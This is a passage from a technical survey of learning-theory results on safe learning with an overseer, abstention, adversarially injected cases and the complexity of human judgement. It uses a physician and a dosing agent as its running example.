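A finite Littlestone dimension is sufficient for safe learning against a full adversary, but it isn't necessary. Cut-offs on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension, yet Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm that learns them safely even when an adversary picks every patient. The algorithm uses no list of policies and no weights.

The agent divides the line into g intervals of equal length. It asks about the first patient in each interval and gives later patients there the same dose. Once it has seen T/g patients in an interval, it splits the interval in half and treats each half as a new interval. If a half contains no earlier query, the agent asks again there.

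The adversary can still carry out its binary search and force a mistake with nearly every patient. But mistakes can happen only in the interval that contains the cut-off. The agent tolerates T/g patients there, at an added risk of at most L/g each, before it halves the interval. The next T/g patients carry at most half that risk, the following ones a quarter, and so on. The total is therefore at most

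(LT/g²) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2LT/g².

With a million patients, L = 1 and 20,000 intervals, this comes to 0.5%, and the agent asks at most 100,000 questions. The adversary has to make the mistakes less and less dangerous to keep the patients close to the cut-off, where the agent is likely to be wrong. Littlestone dimension doesn't reflect this decrease in danger because it counts all mistakes equally.

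The earlier guarantee for a physician whose dose changes a limited number of times along the line uses the same method, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of changes. The method depends on having only one feature. On a line, each change of dose happens at a single point and so affects a single interval, but in ten dimensions the boundary between two doses can run through a huge number of small regions.

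### One agent for each action

The theorems so far assume two actions. For more than two, Plaut, Zhu and Russell use the approach described earlier, in which a separate copy of the two-action agent predicts yes or no for each action. The agent asks for help when any copy would ask or when no copy predicts yes. Otherwise, it takes an action for which some copy predicted yes.

Queries and mistakes both add up across the copies, so the number of actions multiplies both bounds. For 100 doses and a million patients, the 32,000 queries in the earlier table become 3.2 million, which is more than the number of patients. With a trillion patients, the agent would ask for help with about 10% of them.

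Part of this factor looks avoidable. When the physician says "20 mg", her answer shows whether each of the 100 copies was right, so the copies could share the queries the agent makes to learn.

A more thorough solution would use the Natarajan dimension of the original class. The obstacle is that, for smooth inputs, the proof needs a short list of stand-ins that remain accurate while the mix of patients changes, and the bound of (41T)^d on the list's length was proved for two-action classes. Plaut and colleagues think that the dimensions for many actions could probably improve the bounds, but they leave the question open.

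There seems to be no similar obstacle against a full adversary. Littlestone's learner has a version for many actions, and the reductions work with any learner that makes few mistakes. Only the number of queries about unfamiliar patients would still grow with the number of doses.

### The cost of computing

An agent may have enough answers to learn from and still lack the computing power to use them. The algorithm by Plaut, Zhu and Russell consults every policy on a list for each case. Against a full adversary, the list must include, for each policy in the class, one that agrees with it on all T cases, so it can contain up to (eT/d)^d policies. With a million cases, that is 2.7 million policies when d = 1, which a computer can handle, but about 10⁵⁴ when d = 10, which it can't. The list for smooth inputs is even longer, at (41T)^d policies. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm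 is not ready for practical use, partly for this reason, and point to existing techniques that avoid writing out the list.

Littlestone's optimal learner needs no list, but it has to compute Littlestone dimensions, which is no easier. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026) explain in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* that even approximating the dimension within a constant factor is intractable for finite classes. For some infinite classes of finite Littlestone dimension, no computer program can carry out the algorithm.

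Attias and colleagues study learners that rely on a simple subroutine, which only decides whether any policy in the class fits a given set of answers. Earlier learners of this type tracked an enormous number of possible histories of answers, most of which no policy in the class could have produced. Their learner drops each history as soon as the subroutine rejects it.

If the class has VC dimension v, the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma limits the number of histories after t cases to at most the order of t^v. The learner therefore calls the subroutine about T^(v+1) times over T cases. Previously, the exponent could grow exponentially with the Littlestone dimension. Here the computation is limited by the VC dimension, which can be far smaller, while the Littlestone dimension limits the regret.

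For a million cases, T^(v+1) is 10¹² calls when v = 1 and 10⁶⁶ when v = 10, so the improvement makes only very simple classes practical. These faster learners also make more mistakes, and in a realizable problem the number can grow exponentially with the Littlestone dimension.

The new algorithm is designed for problems that need not be realizable, where the number of extra mistakes grows like √T. When cases have two or more features, that is too many for the safety argument above, because the agent cannot reduce ρ fast enough to compensate without asking about a fixed share of its patients.

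### Learning without an overseer

If there is nobody to ask, a small VC dimension no longer guarantees that an agent can learn to act well over many steps. In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) study an agent that learns only from rewards. It plays many separate episodes of H steps and tries to find a policy nearly as good as the best in a given class. When H = 1, with two actions and rewards of 0 or 1, this is ordinary learning from examples, and the agent can succeed exactly when the class has finite VC dimension.

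For longer episodes, they introduce the *spanning capacity* of a policy class. This is the largest number of different situation-action pairs that the policies in the class can reach between them at a single step, in any environment where each action leads to exactly one next situation.

Suppose the policies take a default action everywhere except in at most ℓ situations. The VC dimension of this class is ℓ, but its spanning capacity grows like H^ℓ, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For ℓ = 2 and H = 100, the spanning capacity is about 5,000.

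The contrast is even sharper for cut-offs. In an environment built like the mistake tree for kidney scores, each dose leads to the next score on the corresponding branch. On a grid of about a million scores, different cut-offs lead to about a million different endpoints after 20 steps, although the class has VC dimension 1. If only one endpoint brings a reward, an agent without an overseer can do little better than try them one by one. With an overseer who knows which doses lead there, the agent can ask her at each of the 20 steps and reach the reward on its first attempt.

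Jia and colleagues prove that, for any class, the number of samples the agent needs grows at least in proportion to the spanning capacity, even if a simulator lets the agent try any action in any situation. With a simulator, a number of samples proportional to the spanning capacity is also enough, apart from factors for the required accuracy, the episode length and the logarithm of the number of policies.

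Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity doesn't guarantee efficient learning when chance affects what happens next. In the counterexample, the environment has so many separate puzzles that the agent almost never sees the same one twice, so it can't use what it learned from a failed attempt. For some policy classes, the number of episodes it needs then grows exponentially with H, while the spanning capacity grows much more slowly. Jia and colleagues restore efficient learning by adding a condition called the sunflower property, which roughly requires that each policy depart from a small core of policies only through a few situations.

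The agent with an overseer has a more modest goal than theirs, because it only has to match her. If she never finds the reward, the agent isn't guaranteed to find it either.

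## Learners that may abstain, and the price of making no mistakes

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 drug pairs is fatal. The agent has to approve or refuse each prescription that combines two drugs, without knowing which pair is fatal. The policy class contains 1,000 policies, each of which refuses a different pair and approves the other 999. The VC and Littlestone dimensions are both 1, as with the hospital's single patient with an allergy, so this is one of the easiest problems in learning theory. An agent that approves everything makes only one mistake, but that mistake kills a patient.

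An agent that must never be wrong has to abstain on every new pair until it learns which one is fatal. In the worst case, the 999 harmless pairs come up first and it abstains on all of them. If the pairs first appear in random order, it abstains about 500 times on average. It abstains this often because each harmless pair rules out only one of the 1,000 policies. An agent that approves by default doesn't need these answers, since it guesses right on all 999 harmless pairs.

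### Knowing what one knows

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set out the rules for this kind of learning. An adversary picks the cases. The agent either predicts the right action or says "I don't know", and it sees the answer only if it abstains. One wrong prediction fails the whole run, and the agent tries to abstain as rarely as possible. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) notes that this amounts to an infinite penalty for a mistake and a finite one for an abstention.

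The simplest method keeps every policy that fits the answers so far and predicts only when they all agree. Every abstention then eliminates at least one policy, so an agent with M policies abstains at most M − 1 times. This limit is low enough for some problems. Li, Littman and Walsh imagine a bar where a fight breaks out whenever a certain troublemaker is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 regulars, there are more than a million possible groups of guests but only 380 ways to pick the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so an agent using this method to predict fights abstains at most 379 times.

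They also point out that conjunctions, such as the physician's checklists, can be exponentially harder to learn without mistakes. With 20 items, an agent that gives the reduced dose when unsure makes at most 20 mistakes. But suppose every patient passes exactly 10 items, and the physician keeps choosing the reduced dose. Whenever a patient passes a new combination of 10, the physician's list might consist of exactly those items, which would call for the full dose. An agent that must never be wrong may therefore have to abstain on all 184,756 combinations.

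Li, Littman and Walsh left open the problem of finding a dimension that predicts the number of abstentions. Zhang and Chaudhuri solved it for deterministic agents with two actions in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016). Their dimension gives the exact number of mistakes and abstentions that an adversary can force on an agent allowed at most a fixed number of mistakes.

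In an ordinary mistake tree, the adversary has to contradict each prediction, so it needs a tree in which every path is long. If the agent abstains, the adversary has no prediction to contradict and can give whichever answer reveals less, so a single long path is enough. With 1,000 possible cut-offs, the adversary can go through the scores from lowest to highest. Each answer removes only one cut-off, so the agent abstains 999 times. An agent that never abstains makes at most 9 mistakes on the same class.

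### Trading mistakes for abstentions

The agent can avoid most of those 999 abstentions if it is allowed one mistake. In the method given by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, the agent counts how many of its 1,000 policies prescribe each action in the new case. It follows the larger group if the smaller one has fewer than √1,000 policies, or about 32, and otherwise abstains.

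Each abstention before the mistake eliminates at least 32 policies, so there can be at most 31 such abstentions. The mistake leaves fewer than 32 policies. From then on, the agent predicts only when they all agree, so it abstains at most 30 more times. In general, an agent that may make k mistakes needs at most (k + 1) M^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only a few eggs to break.

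For cut-offs, the extended dimension gives the exact trade-off. The table shows it for 1,000 possible cut-offs.

| Mistakes the agent may make | Mistakes and abstentions together, at worst |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 9 | 9 |

No such compromise exists in the fatal-pair example, because the agent needs up to 999 abstentions if it may make no mistakes and none if it may make one. More generally, suppose up to ℓ pairs out of an unlimited number are fatal. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that an adversary can force any number of abstentions on an agent that may make fewer than ℓ mistakes. An agent that may make ℓ mistakes never has to abstain.

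The same problem arises even when the agent knows almost everything about the overseer's rule. If the physician follows a written protocol with at most one exception, and nobody knows which case it is, any new case might be the exception. Although one exception in a thousand patients hardly matters for ordinary learning, an agent that must never be wrong may have to abstain forever if the number of possible cases is unlimited.

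An agent can also make fewer mistakes by abstaining a modest number of times. For checklists, Sayedi and colleagues describe a fast method that tracks which items the agent has not yet settled as on or off the physician's list. When the settled items don't decide the dose, the agent predicts the reduced dose if the patient fails two or more unsettled items and abstains if the patient fails only one. A wrong prediction shows that none of the failed items is on the list, so it settles at least two of them, while an abstention settles one. With 20 items, the agent makes at most 10 mistakes instead of 20, and at most 20 mistakes and abstentions combined.

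### Never erring on ordinary patients

An agent may need far fewer abstentions if patients come independently from one population instead of from an adversary. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies this case, which researchers now call *perfect selective classification*. After m answers, the agent again predicts only where all the remaining policies agree. The other cases form the *disagreement region*. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no method that is always right can predict more often.

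With M policies, the share of patients on whom this agent abstains is, with probability 1 − δ, at most of the order of

(M + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Ordinary learning needs only log M instead of M. If all 1,000 drug pairs are equally common, the agent still has about a 0.7% chance of not having seen the fatal one after 5,000 answers.

For infinite classes there may be no guarantee. Suppose the physician weighs two test results against a threshold, and the patients' results all lie on a circle. A straight line can separate any one patient from all the others. If everybody so far got the full dose, the next patient could still be the exception, so the agent abstains on every new patient. Such a population is unlikely. If the test results follow a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the share of abstentions falls like 1/m, up to a power of log m. The method is easy to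 compute for linear rules. The agent adds the new patient to its records, first with one dose and then with the other, and abstains if a flat boundary can still separate the two groups in both cases.

The *disagreement coefficient* measures how well a population suits this method. For each share r, consider the policies that differ from the physician's in at most a share r of cases. The coefficient is the largest value, over all r, of the share of cases on which these policies do not all agree, divided by r. For a cut-off on evenly spread scores, these policies have cut-offs at most r to either side of the physician's, so they disagree on a share 2r of cases and the coefficient is 2. For the fatal pair, any two policies differ on only 2 pairs in 1,000, but there is no pair on which all the policies agree, so the coefficient is 1 divided by 0.002, or 500.

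*Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) connects these ideas to active learning, in which the agent chooses which cases to ask about. For the same bell-shaped populations, an agent that asks only about cases in the disagreement region can learn a linear rule from exponentially fewer answers.

The *star number* covers the worst-case population. It is the size of the largest set of cases for which some policy in the class has, for each case, a rival that differs from it on that case and on no other case in the set. For the fatal pair it is 999. For cut-offs it is 2, because only the nearest patient on each side of the cut-off can change dose without another patient's dose changing too. For intervals it is infinite. Suppose the physician's interval contains no patients, so everyone gets the reduced dose. Then for any patient, a rival policy with a tiny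 interval around that patient changes only that patient's dose.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) shows that a learner that is never wrong can keep its abstentions sublinear in the number of rounds T, for every population, exactly when the star number s is finite. It then abstains at most about s log T times. Intervals fail this test because their star number is infinite, even though their VC dimension is 2.

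### Strange cases in an ordinary stream

Most patients in a hospital resemble those of earlier years, but a few may have a syndrome that the agent has never encountered. In Goel and colleagues' model, ordinary patients come independently from a fixed population, and an adversary can insert any number of other patients among them. The agent never finds out which patients the adversary inserted. A single policy in the class fits all of the physician's answers. A wrong prediction counts as a mistake for any patient, but abstaining on an inserted patient carries no penalty. The agent therefore tries to avoid both mistakes and *needless abstentions*, which are abstentions on ordinary patients.

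For cut-offs, the learner can avoid mistakes entirely by abstaining only on scores in the gap where the cut-off may still lie. The adversary can place any number of patients in this gap, but abstaining on them is not penalized, and their answers can only narrow the gap. The nth ordinary patient falls in the gap only if their score is the nearest to the cut-off, from above or below, among the first n ordinary patients, which has probability at most 2/n. Over a million ordinary patients, this adds up to fewer than 30 needless abstentions on average, even though cut-offs have infinite Littlestone dimension.

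The same caution doesn't work for intervals, because the agent would have to abstain on everyone as long as no patient had fallen inside the physician's interval. Goel and colleagues let it take a risk by predicting the reduced dose for any patient who lies between two others who received it. If the prediction is wrong, the agent has found the interval, so it makes at most one mistake this way. Its needless abstentions grow only like log T. When a mistake can be fatal, though, taking this risk leads to the same problem as the fatal pair.

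### The weighted shattering potential

To handle every class with finite VC dimension d, Goel and colleagues first assume that the agent knows the population of ordinary patients. It can then calculate ρₖ, the probability that the remaining policies shatter k random ordinary patients. For k = 1, this is the share of ordinary patients for whom the remaining policies disagree about the dose.

When a new patient arrives, the agent works out what ρₖ would become after each possible answer. If both answers would leave at least 60% of ρₖ, the agent abstains. Otherwise it predicts the answer that would leave more, so a mistake cuts ρₖ by at least 40%. The agent starts with k = d and lowers k by one once ρₖ falls to T^(−k), which takes on the order of k log T mistakes. Over all values of k, the agent makes on the order of d² log T mistakes, with at most 6d needless abstentions on average. Goel and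 colleagues conjectured that the number of mistakes should grow only in proportion to d.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, proved this in November 2026. They replace the separate levels with one number, the *weighted shattering potential*:

Θ = 1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d.

The designers choose the positive number β. The agent abstains if both possible answers would leave more than three quarters of Θ, and otherwise predicts the answer that would leave more.

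Every mistake therefore leaves at most three quarters of Θ. At the start, Θ is at most (1 + β)^d, and it never falls below 1, because the physician's own policy always remains. The number of mistakes is thus at most

d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

The limit on needless abstentions comes from comparing groups of different sizes. For any patient, the amounts of Θ that the two answers would leave add up to at most Θ plus the weight of the groups that the remaining policies can shatter together with that patient. If the agent abstains, the two amounts add up to more than 1.5Θ, so this extra weight is more than half of Θ. But a group of k that the policies shatter together with one more ordinary patient is a shattered group of k + 1, which counts β times as much in Θ. For ordinary patients, the extra weight is therefore at most Θ/β on average and exceeds half of Θ with probability at most 2/β. Over T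 patients, the agent makes at most 2T/β needless abstentions on average.

### If each mistake could be fatal

Suppose the physician weighs four test results against a threshold, so d = 5, and the agent treats a million patients. With β = T, the bound allows about 240 mistakes and an average of at most two needless abstentions. The next table shows what happens if the designers accept more abstentions.

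| Needless abstentions, at most | Share of patients | Mistakes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0002% | 240 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 132 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 92 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 52 |

These limits are for the worst adversary, and a real agent might make far fewer mistakes. But a safety guarantee that allowed 240 deaths, or even 52, would be unacceptable. The limit also rises with T when β = T, whereas safety requires the total danger to shrink as the planned run gets longer.

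The method allows some mistakes that an agent could avoid. For a cut-off with β equal to a million, an adversary that always picks the midpoint of the open range can force 20 mistakes before the agent starts to abstain. The earlier method for cut-offs makes no mistakes but abstains needlessly fewer than 30 times. If mistakes are lethal and the star number is small, the more cautious method is clearly better.

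Making each mistake less harmful would also reduce the danger. If each mistake added a risk of 1 in 100,000, as it might under the overseer-based guarantee, 240 mistakes would add about 0.24% in total. The injection model has no such limit on the risk per mistake, and an inserted patient may be unlike anyone the agent has met.

Abstentions that don't count against the agent can still take up a lot of the physician's time. If half of the million patients are inserted, the agent may leave 500,000 cases to her even if it never abstains needlessly. She still has to treat those patients, though she doesn't have to report her decisions, because this agent learns only from its mistakes.

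### When the agent does not know the population

A hospital could estimate its usual population from old records only if it were sure they contained no strange cases. The agent can't rely on the patients it has met, since the adversary may have inserted many of them. In an example from Blanchard and colleagues, the agent tries to estimate ρ₁ by leaving out each past patient in turn and checking whether the other answers settle that patient's dose. If the adversary inserts many copies of one patient, each copy settles the dose for the others. The estimate then falls towards zero, although the agent has learned nothing from the copies.

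Goel and colleagues found methods that work without knowledge of the population for classes of VC dimension 1 and for rules that prescribe one action inside a box and another outside it. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, February 2026) extended this to every class with finite VC dimension. Its method combines many learners that each treat a different selection of past patients as the ordinary ones, so at least one learner has the right selection.

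In November, Blanchard and colleagues improved the bounds. Their agent looks for groups of past patients whose doses the rest of the record does not constrain at all, rather than estimating probabilities. It sums over these groups, weighting a group of k patients by about β^k. Copies cannot dilute this sum, because the agent never divides it by the number of patients. Each new patient can raise the sum by only a small factor, while each mistake cuts it by at least a quarter, so the number of mistakes is at most proportional to βT. The number of needless abstentions is of the order of d/β, because ordinary patients arrive in random order and few of them would make the agent abstain if they came last.

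The following table lists the results in terms of T and d, without constants. The February 2026 row also omits powers of log T.

| Date | Population | Classes | Mistakes | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | known | finite VC dimension | d² log T | d |
| November 2026 | known | finite VC dimension | d log T | at most 2 |
| 2023 | unknown | VC dimension 1 | √(T log T) | √(T log T) |
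| February 2026 | unknown | finite VC dimension | T^(3/4) | d² T^(3/4) |
| November 2026 | unknown | finite VC dimension | √(dT) | √(dT) |

For d = 5 and a million patients, √(dT) is about 2,200. With the theorem's constants, the limit on mistakes is about 15,300, compared with 240 for a known population.

The last row is the best possible, up to constants. The proof uses a sequence of many fatal-pair problems. In a simplified version, a million prescriptions come in 1,000 batches of 1,000, and each batch draws at random from its own 1,000 options, one of which is fatal. One randomly chosen batch is the ordinary population, and the adversary inserted the rest. An agent that approves everything new makes about 630 mistakes, because the fatal option turns up in about 63% of the batches. An agent that abstains on new options until it has found the fatal one abstains about 430 times per batch,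 but only its abstentions in the ordinary batch are needless.

With 100 batches of 10,000, the adversary can make the learner choose between about 63 mistakes and about 4,300 needless abstentions. The batches form successive levels of a tree, in which each new set of options branches off from the previous fatal option, and this keeps the VC dimension at 1. Yu and Blanchard proved this trade-off for VC dimension 1, and the November paper extended it to every VC dimension d.

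It follows that, for some classes, if the share of cases on which an agent needlessly abstains shrinks toward zero as runs get longer, the agent must make more and more mistakes. Cut-offs are not among those classes, because the cautious method for them doesn't use the population.

These bounds assume that the adversary fixes its inserted patients in advance. Blanchard and colleagues let the adversary react to the agent and prove a similar trade-off for linear rules with p test results, plus a term of order p⁵ log⁵ T. For four test results and a million patients, this term is more than 500 million, so the bound is uninformative at that scale. It remains open whether every class of finite VC dimension allows a comparable result.

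### A safe default and nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent with no overseer. Suppose no physician is on call at night. The agent has a dosing routine that works well for typical patients, and it can either follow the routine or leave the treatment unchanged. Leaving the treatment unchanged always has a value of 0. Following the routine has a value of at most 1, with no lower limit.

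Each patient is represented by a list of n numbers. The most typical patient is at zero, and the routine does some good there. The routine's value changes by at most L for each unit of distance between patients. The agent observes a noisy result when it follows the routine and learns nothing when it abstains. Its regret is the total value it loses by not making the better of these two choices for every patient.

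Liaw and Plaut first prove that such an agent has to be cautious. If extremely unusual patients are common enough that the average distance from zero is infinite, an agent that always follows the routine for its first patient can have infinite expected regret. Waiting for a fixed number of patients before the first attempt doesn't help. This result applies to many standard algorithms, because they begin by trying every action once, whatever the case.

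They also prove that in some cases no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret. Suppose every patient in a run of length T is at distance T from the typical one, and the routine might be worth 1 for all of them or 1 − LT for all of them. With L = 1 and 1,000 patients, a single attempt could lose 999, but an agent that never tries could miss out on 1,000. This is the Heaven or Hell problem with a third option, abstaining, which is safe but may mean missing out on a large reward.

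For any fixed population, their algorithm does achieve sublinear regret. It always abstains on patients farther than ln T from the typical one. It divides the remaining space into small cubes and follows the routine in each cube until the results there show, with high confidence, that the routine does harm throughout the cube. For a million patients, ln T is about 14, so a failed attempt costs at most about 14L. The regret is at most of the order of

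(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise and P is the probability that a patient is too unusual to try.

If there is one feature, L + σ² = 1 and the bound has no further constant factor, its first term is about 1.9 million for a million patients. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most a million, so the bound is uninformative at that size and becomes useful only after about 25 million patients. The second term can also be large. If the probability of a distance above r falls like 1/r, the agent abstains on about 7% of a million patients because they are too unusual.

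This bound does not include a VC dimension because the agent has no overseer's rule to infer. It has to learn where the routine is dangerous by sometimes causing harm. Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that, in their model, a long enough run can make up for any error. A loss of 1,000 cancels everything the agent could gain from 1,000 patients, but it hardly matters over a billion. Sublinear regret is therefore a weaker guarantee than the overseer-based one, in which the total added risk of catastrophe goes to zero.

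The default must also be safe for every patient. If someone arrives at night with a dangerous infection, leaving the treatment unchanged may kill them.

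## How simple human judgements of danger are

The guarantees for a learning agent require the overseer's rule to belong to a policy class of limited dimension. Nobody appears to have measured the dimension of a working physician's judgement, so the evidence that such a class exists is indirect. It comes from formal models of how people choose, experiments, and court archives. The opposing argument, an old one from law and ethics, is that no short rule covers its own exceptions.

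### Choosing under uncertainty

A patient has a serious infection, and the laboratory does not yet know which of ten bacteria is causing it. The physician must choose between two antibiotics, each of which works well against some of the bacteria and badly against others. The agent knows how well each drug works against each bacterium, but not how the physician handles her uncertainty.

In the standard economic model, *expected utility*, she gives each bacterium a probability, works out the average benefit of each drug and picks the drug with the higher average. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) gives the VC dimension of this class of decision rules as the number of possible states of the world, which here is ten. By Pabbaraju's bound, after seeing about 13,000 of her choices, the agent would be wrong in at most 1% of new cases, with 95%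 confidence.

Many people do not choose this way. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People often prefer to bet on the first urn, whether the bet is on red or on black. No probabilities fit both preferences, because red and black in the second urn cannot both be less likely than one half.

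Two well-known economic models allow such choices. *Choquet expected utility* gives a weight to every group of bacteria, and a group's weight need not equal the sum of its members' weights. A drug's value is its worst result plus each step up to its next better result, with each step multiplied by the weight of the group against which the drug does at least that well. Ten bacteria form 1,024 groups, so the agent has far more to learn. Basu and Echenique show that the model's VC dimension is at least 252 and at most 1,025.

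The lower figure, 252, is the number of groups of five. A group cannot weigh less than a smaller group it contains, but no group of five contains another, so the physician can treat each one as likely or unlikely independently of the rest. Pabbaraju's bound now gives between 250,000 and a million choices. With 20 bacteria, the dimension is above 180,000.

In the *max–min* model, the physician has a set of probability assignments that she finds plausible. She compares each drug's lowest average benefit across the set and picks the drug for which it is higher. The VC dimension is 2 if there are two bacteria and infinite if there are three or more.

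The infinite case is easier to see with three bacteria, where each probability assignment is a point in a triangle and the physician's set is a region without dents. For any number of points on a circle inside the triangle, one can design a drug for each point that does worse than a safe alternative only in a thin sliver around that point. She rejects a drug exactly when her region reaches into its sliver. Her region could be the polygon whose corners are any selection of these points, so she could reject any combination of the drugs and accept the rest.

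This result is awkward, because many people would want an overseer to use max–min when a mistake could be fatal. Basu and Echenique point out that one remedy is to limit the number of corners the region may have. If the physician considers only five scenarios and their mixtures, the dimension is finite. The infinite dimension also depends on questions aimed at ever thinner slivers. A polygon with a few corners comes close to any region without dents, so with smooth inputs an agent that assumed a few corners should still predict nearly all of the physician's choices.

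All these figures assume the agent knows how much the physician values each outcome. If it also had to learn how she compares kidney damage with another week of fever, the dimension would rise in all three models. Even expected utility gives no protection against a full adversary, because with two bacteria her rule is a cut-off on a single probability, and cut-offs on a continuous scale have infinite Littlestone dimension.

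### One cue at a time

Psychologists who study decisions under time pressure have proposed much simpler models. Suppose two patients need the last bed in intensive care. A physician who uses the *take-the-best* heuristic looks first at the cue she considers most informative, such as whether the patient needs a ventilator. If only one of them does, that patient gets the bed. Otherwise she checks the next cue, and she continues until she finds one on which the patients differ, then ignores the rest. Such a rule is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way.

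*On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* (Schmitt and Martignon, 2006) proves that lexicographic rules on n yes/no cues have VC dimension exactly n, if the agent knows neither the order of the cues nor which value of each one wins. With nine cues the dimension is 9, because each rule is also a weighted sum in which every cue counts for more than all later cues together. Counting the possible rules, of which there are about 186 million, shows only that the dimension is at most 27.

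Since there are finitely many rules, the Littlestone dimension is also at most 27. An adversary could therefore force at most 27 mistakes, whereas there is no limit on the mistakes it could force if the overseer used expected utility. If physicians decide this way, their judgements would be very easy for an agent to learn.

Finding the physician's rule is harder if she sometimes departs from it. When some order of cues fits all her answers, a greedy method finds one. The method picks a cue that makes no errors, sets aside the pairs that this cue decides, and repeats the search on the rest. Schmitt and Martignon prove that when no order fits perfectly, finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can even guarantee to come within a constant factor of the fewest errors. With nine cues, a computer can still try all 186 million rules, but 20 cues can be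 put in more than 10¹⁸ orders.

A related model, the *fast-and-frugal tree*, classifies one case at a time through a short series of yes/no questions. At least one answer to each question decides the case immediately. If the agent knows that the physician asks three questions out of a possible 20, at most 437,760 trees are possible, so both dimensions are at most 18.

*The power of simplicity* describes a tree of this kind for emergency patients with chest pain. Doctors at a Michigan hospital, worried about lawsuits, were sending about 90% of these patients to the coronary care unit, although only about 25% needed it. A chart with some 50 probabilities led to better decisions, but the doctors disliked using something they did not understand. Two researchers then replaced the chart with three questions.

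The tree is evidence that a short rule can be enough to decide which patients to send to the unit, but since the researchers introduced it to change what the doctors did, it doesn't show that the doctors had already been following such a rule. Their earlier practice was close to an even simpler rule, "send everyone", and an agent that learned it from them would have overcrowded the unit just as they did.

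### Two or three factors behind the fear of hazards

The best-known evidence that human judgements of danger are simple comes from psychometric studies of risk, which Paul Slovic reviewed in *Perception of risk* (1987). In one of them, people rated 81 hazards, from caffeine to nuclear weapons, on 18 characteristics such as how new, how controllable and how deadly each one was. Ratings on different characteristics were strongly correlated, and two factors captured most of the pattern. "Dread" combined lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential for catastrophe. "Unknown risk" was higher for hazards that were new, invisible or slow to do harm. Some studies found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

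If people called something dangerous whenever a weighted sum of two factors passed a threshold, the VC dimension of their rule would be only 3. With three factors it would be 4.

However, these studies mostly analyse average ratings, and averaging makes judgement look simpler than it is. Suppose that shared factors explain 20% of the variation in each person's ratings, and the other 80% is peculiar to that person. In the average of 100 people's ratings, the peculiarities mostly cancel out, and the shared factors explain about 96% of the remaining variation. Critics such as the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg have objected that the factors fit individuals' ratings far less well than averages. An agent with one physician on call has to learn that physician's judgement, including its peculiarities.

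The factors are also feelings and impressions that people report, such as dread, and a patient's record doesn't include them. An agent would first have to learn how dread depends on the facts of a case, and that may be most of what it has to learn. The people in these studies rated whole kinds of hazard, so a rating of surgery as moderately risky, for example, wouldn't show which operations to refuse.

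Slovic also compared how laypeople and experts ranked the risk of 30 hazards. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' ratings followed yearly deaths more closely than the laypeople's did. Each group may have used a simple rule, but knowing the laypeople's two factors would not have helped an agent predict the experts' ratings.

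### How much noise people can learn

The VC dimension of human judgement is hard to measure directly, as Zhu, Rogers and Gibson (2009) explain in *Human Rademacher Complexity*. To show that people can shatter 20 cases, an experimenter would have to test more than a million labellings. To show that the dimension is no higher, the experimenter would have to rule out every set of 21 cases, and there may be infinitely many.

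They measured something else, *Rademacher complexity*, which is a class's ability to fit random labels. Draw n cases and give each one a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by flipping a coin. If f(xᵢ) is the label that rule f gives to case xᵢ, the complexity is the average, over many such draws, of

max over f of | (2/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) |.

The value is 2 if the class can match any labels and close to 0 if it can match almost none. A class that can match any labels can also fit noise, so its fit to past cases is little evidence of how it will do on new ones.

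Eighty students, in eight groups of ten, each had three minutes to study 5, 10, 20 or 40 items labelled A or B. They did not know that the labels were random. The items were either computer-generated shapes, ranging from spiky to smooth, or English words. After ten arithmetic problems to clear their short-term memory, the students labelled the same items themselves.

With five words, the complexity was 1.76, which means the students got about 94% of the labels right. Nine of the ten students in that group believed they had found a rule. One student remembered the five words by making up a story about a queen who sits in a meadow until somebody throws a grenade. With 40 items, the published error bounds imply a complexity of about 0.67 for words and 0.29 for shapes. Guessing would give about 0.25, so the students had learned almost nothing about the 40 shapes.

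The experimenters then gave 40 other students real rules to learn, with either 5 or 40 examples, and tested them on 100 new items. Theory predicts an upper limit on each student's error rate on new items, based on their error rate on the examples, and all 40 students stayed within it. With five examples, the limit was above 100%, so no student could have exceeded it. When students learned from 40 shapes divided at a single point along the scale, the limit was between 34% and 39%, and they were wrong on 1% to 14% of new shapes.

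People can overfit to a small set of examples. Five students each saw five words sorted by length. All of them labelled those five correctly, but then got between 26% and 69% of the new words wrong. One student thought the category was "things you can go inside".

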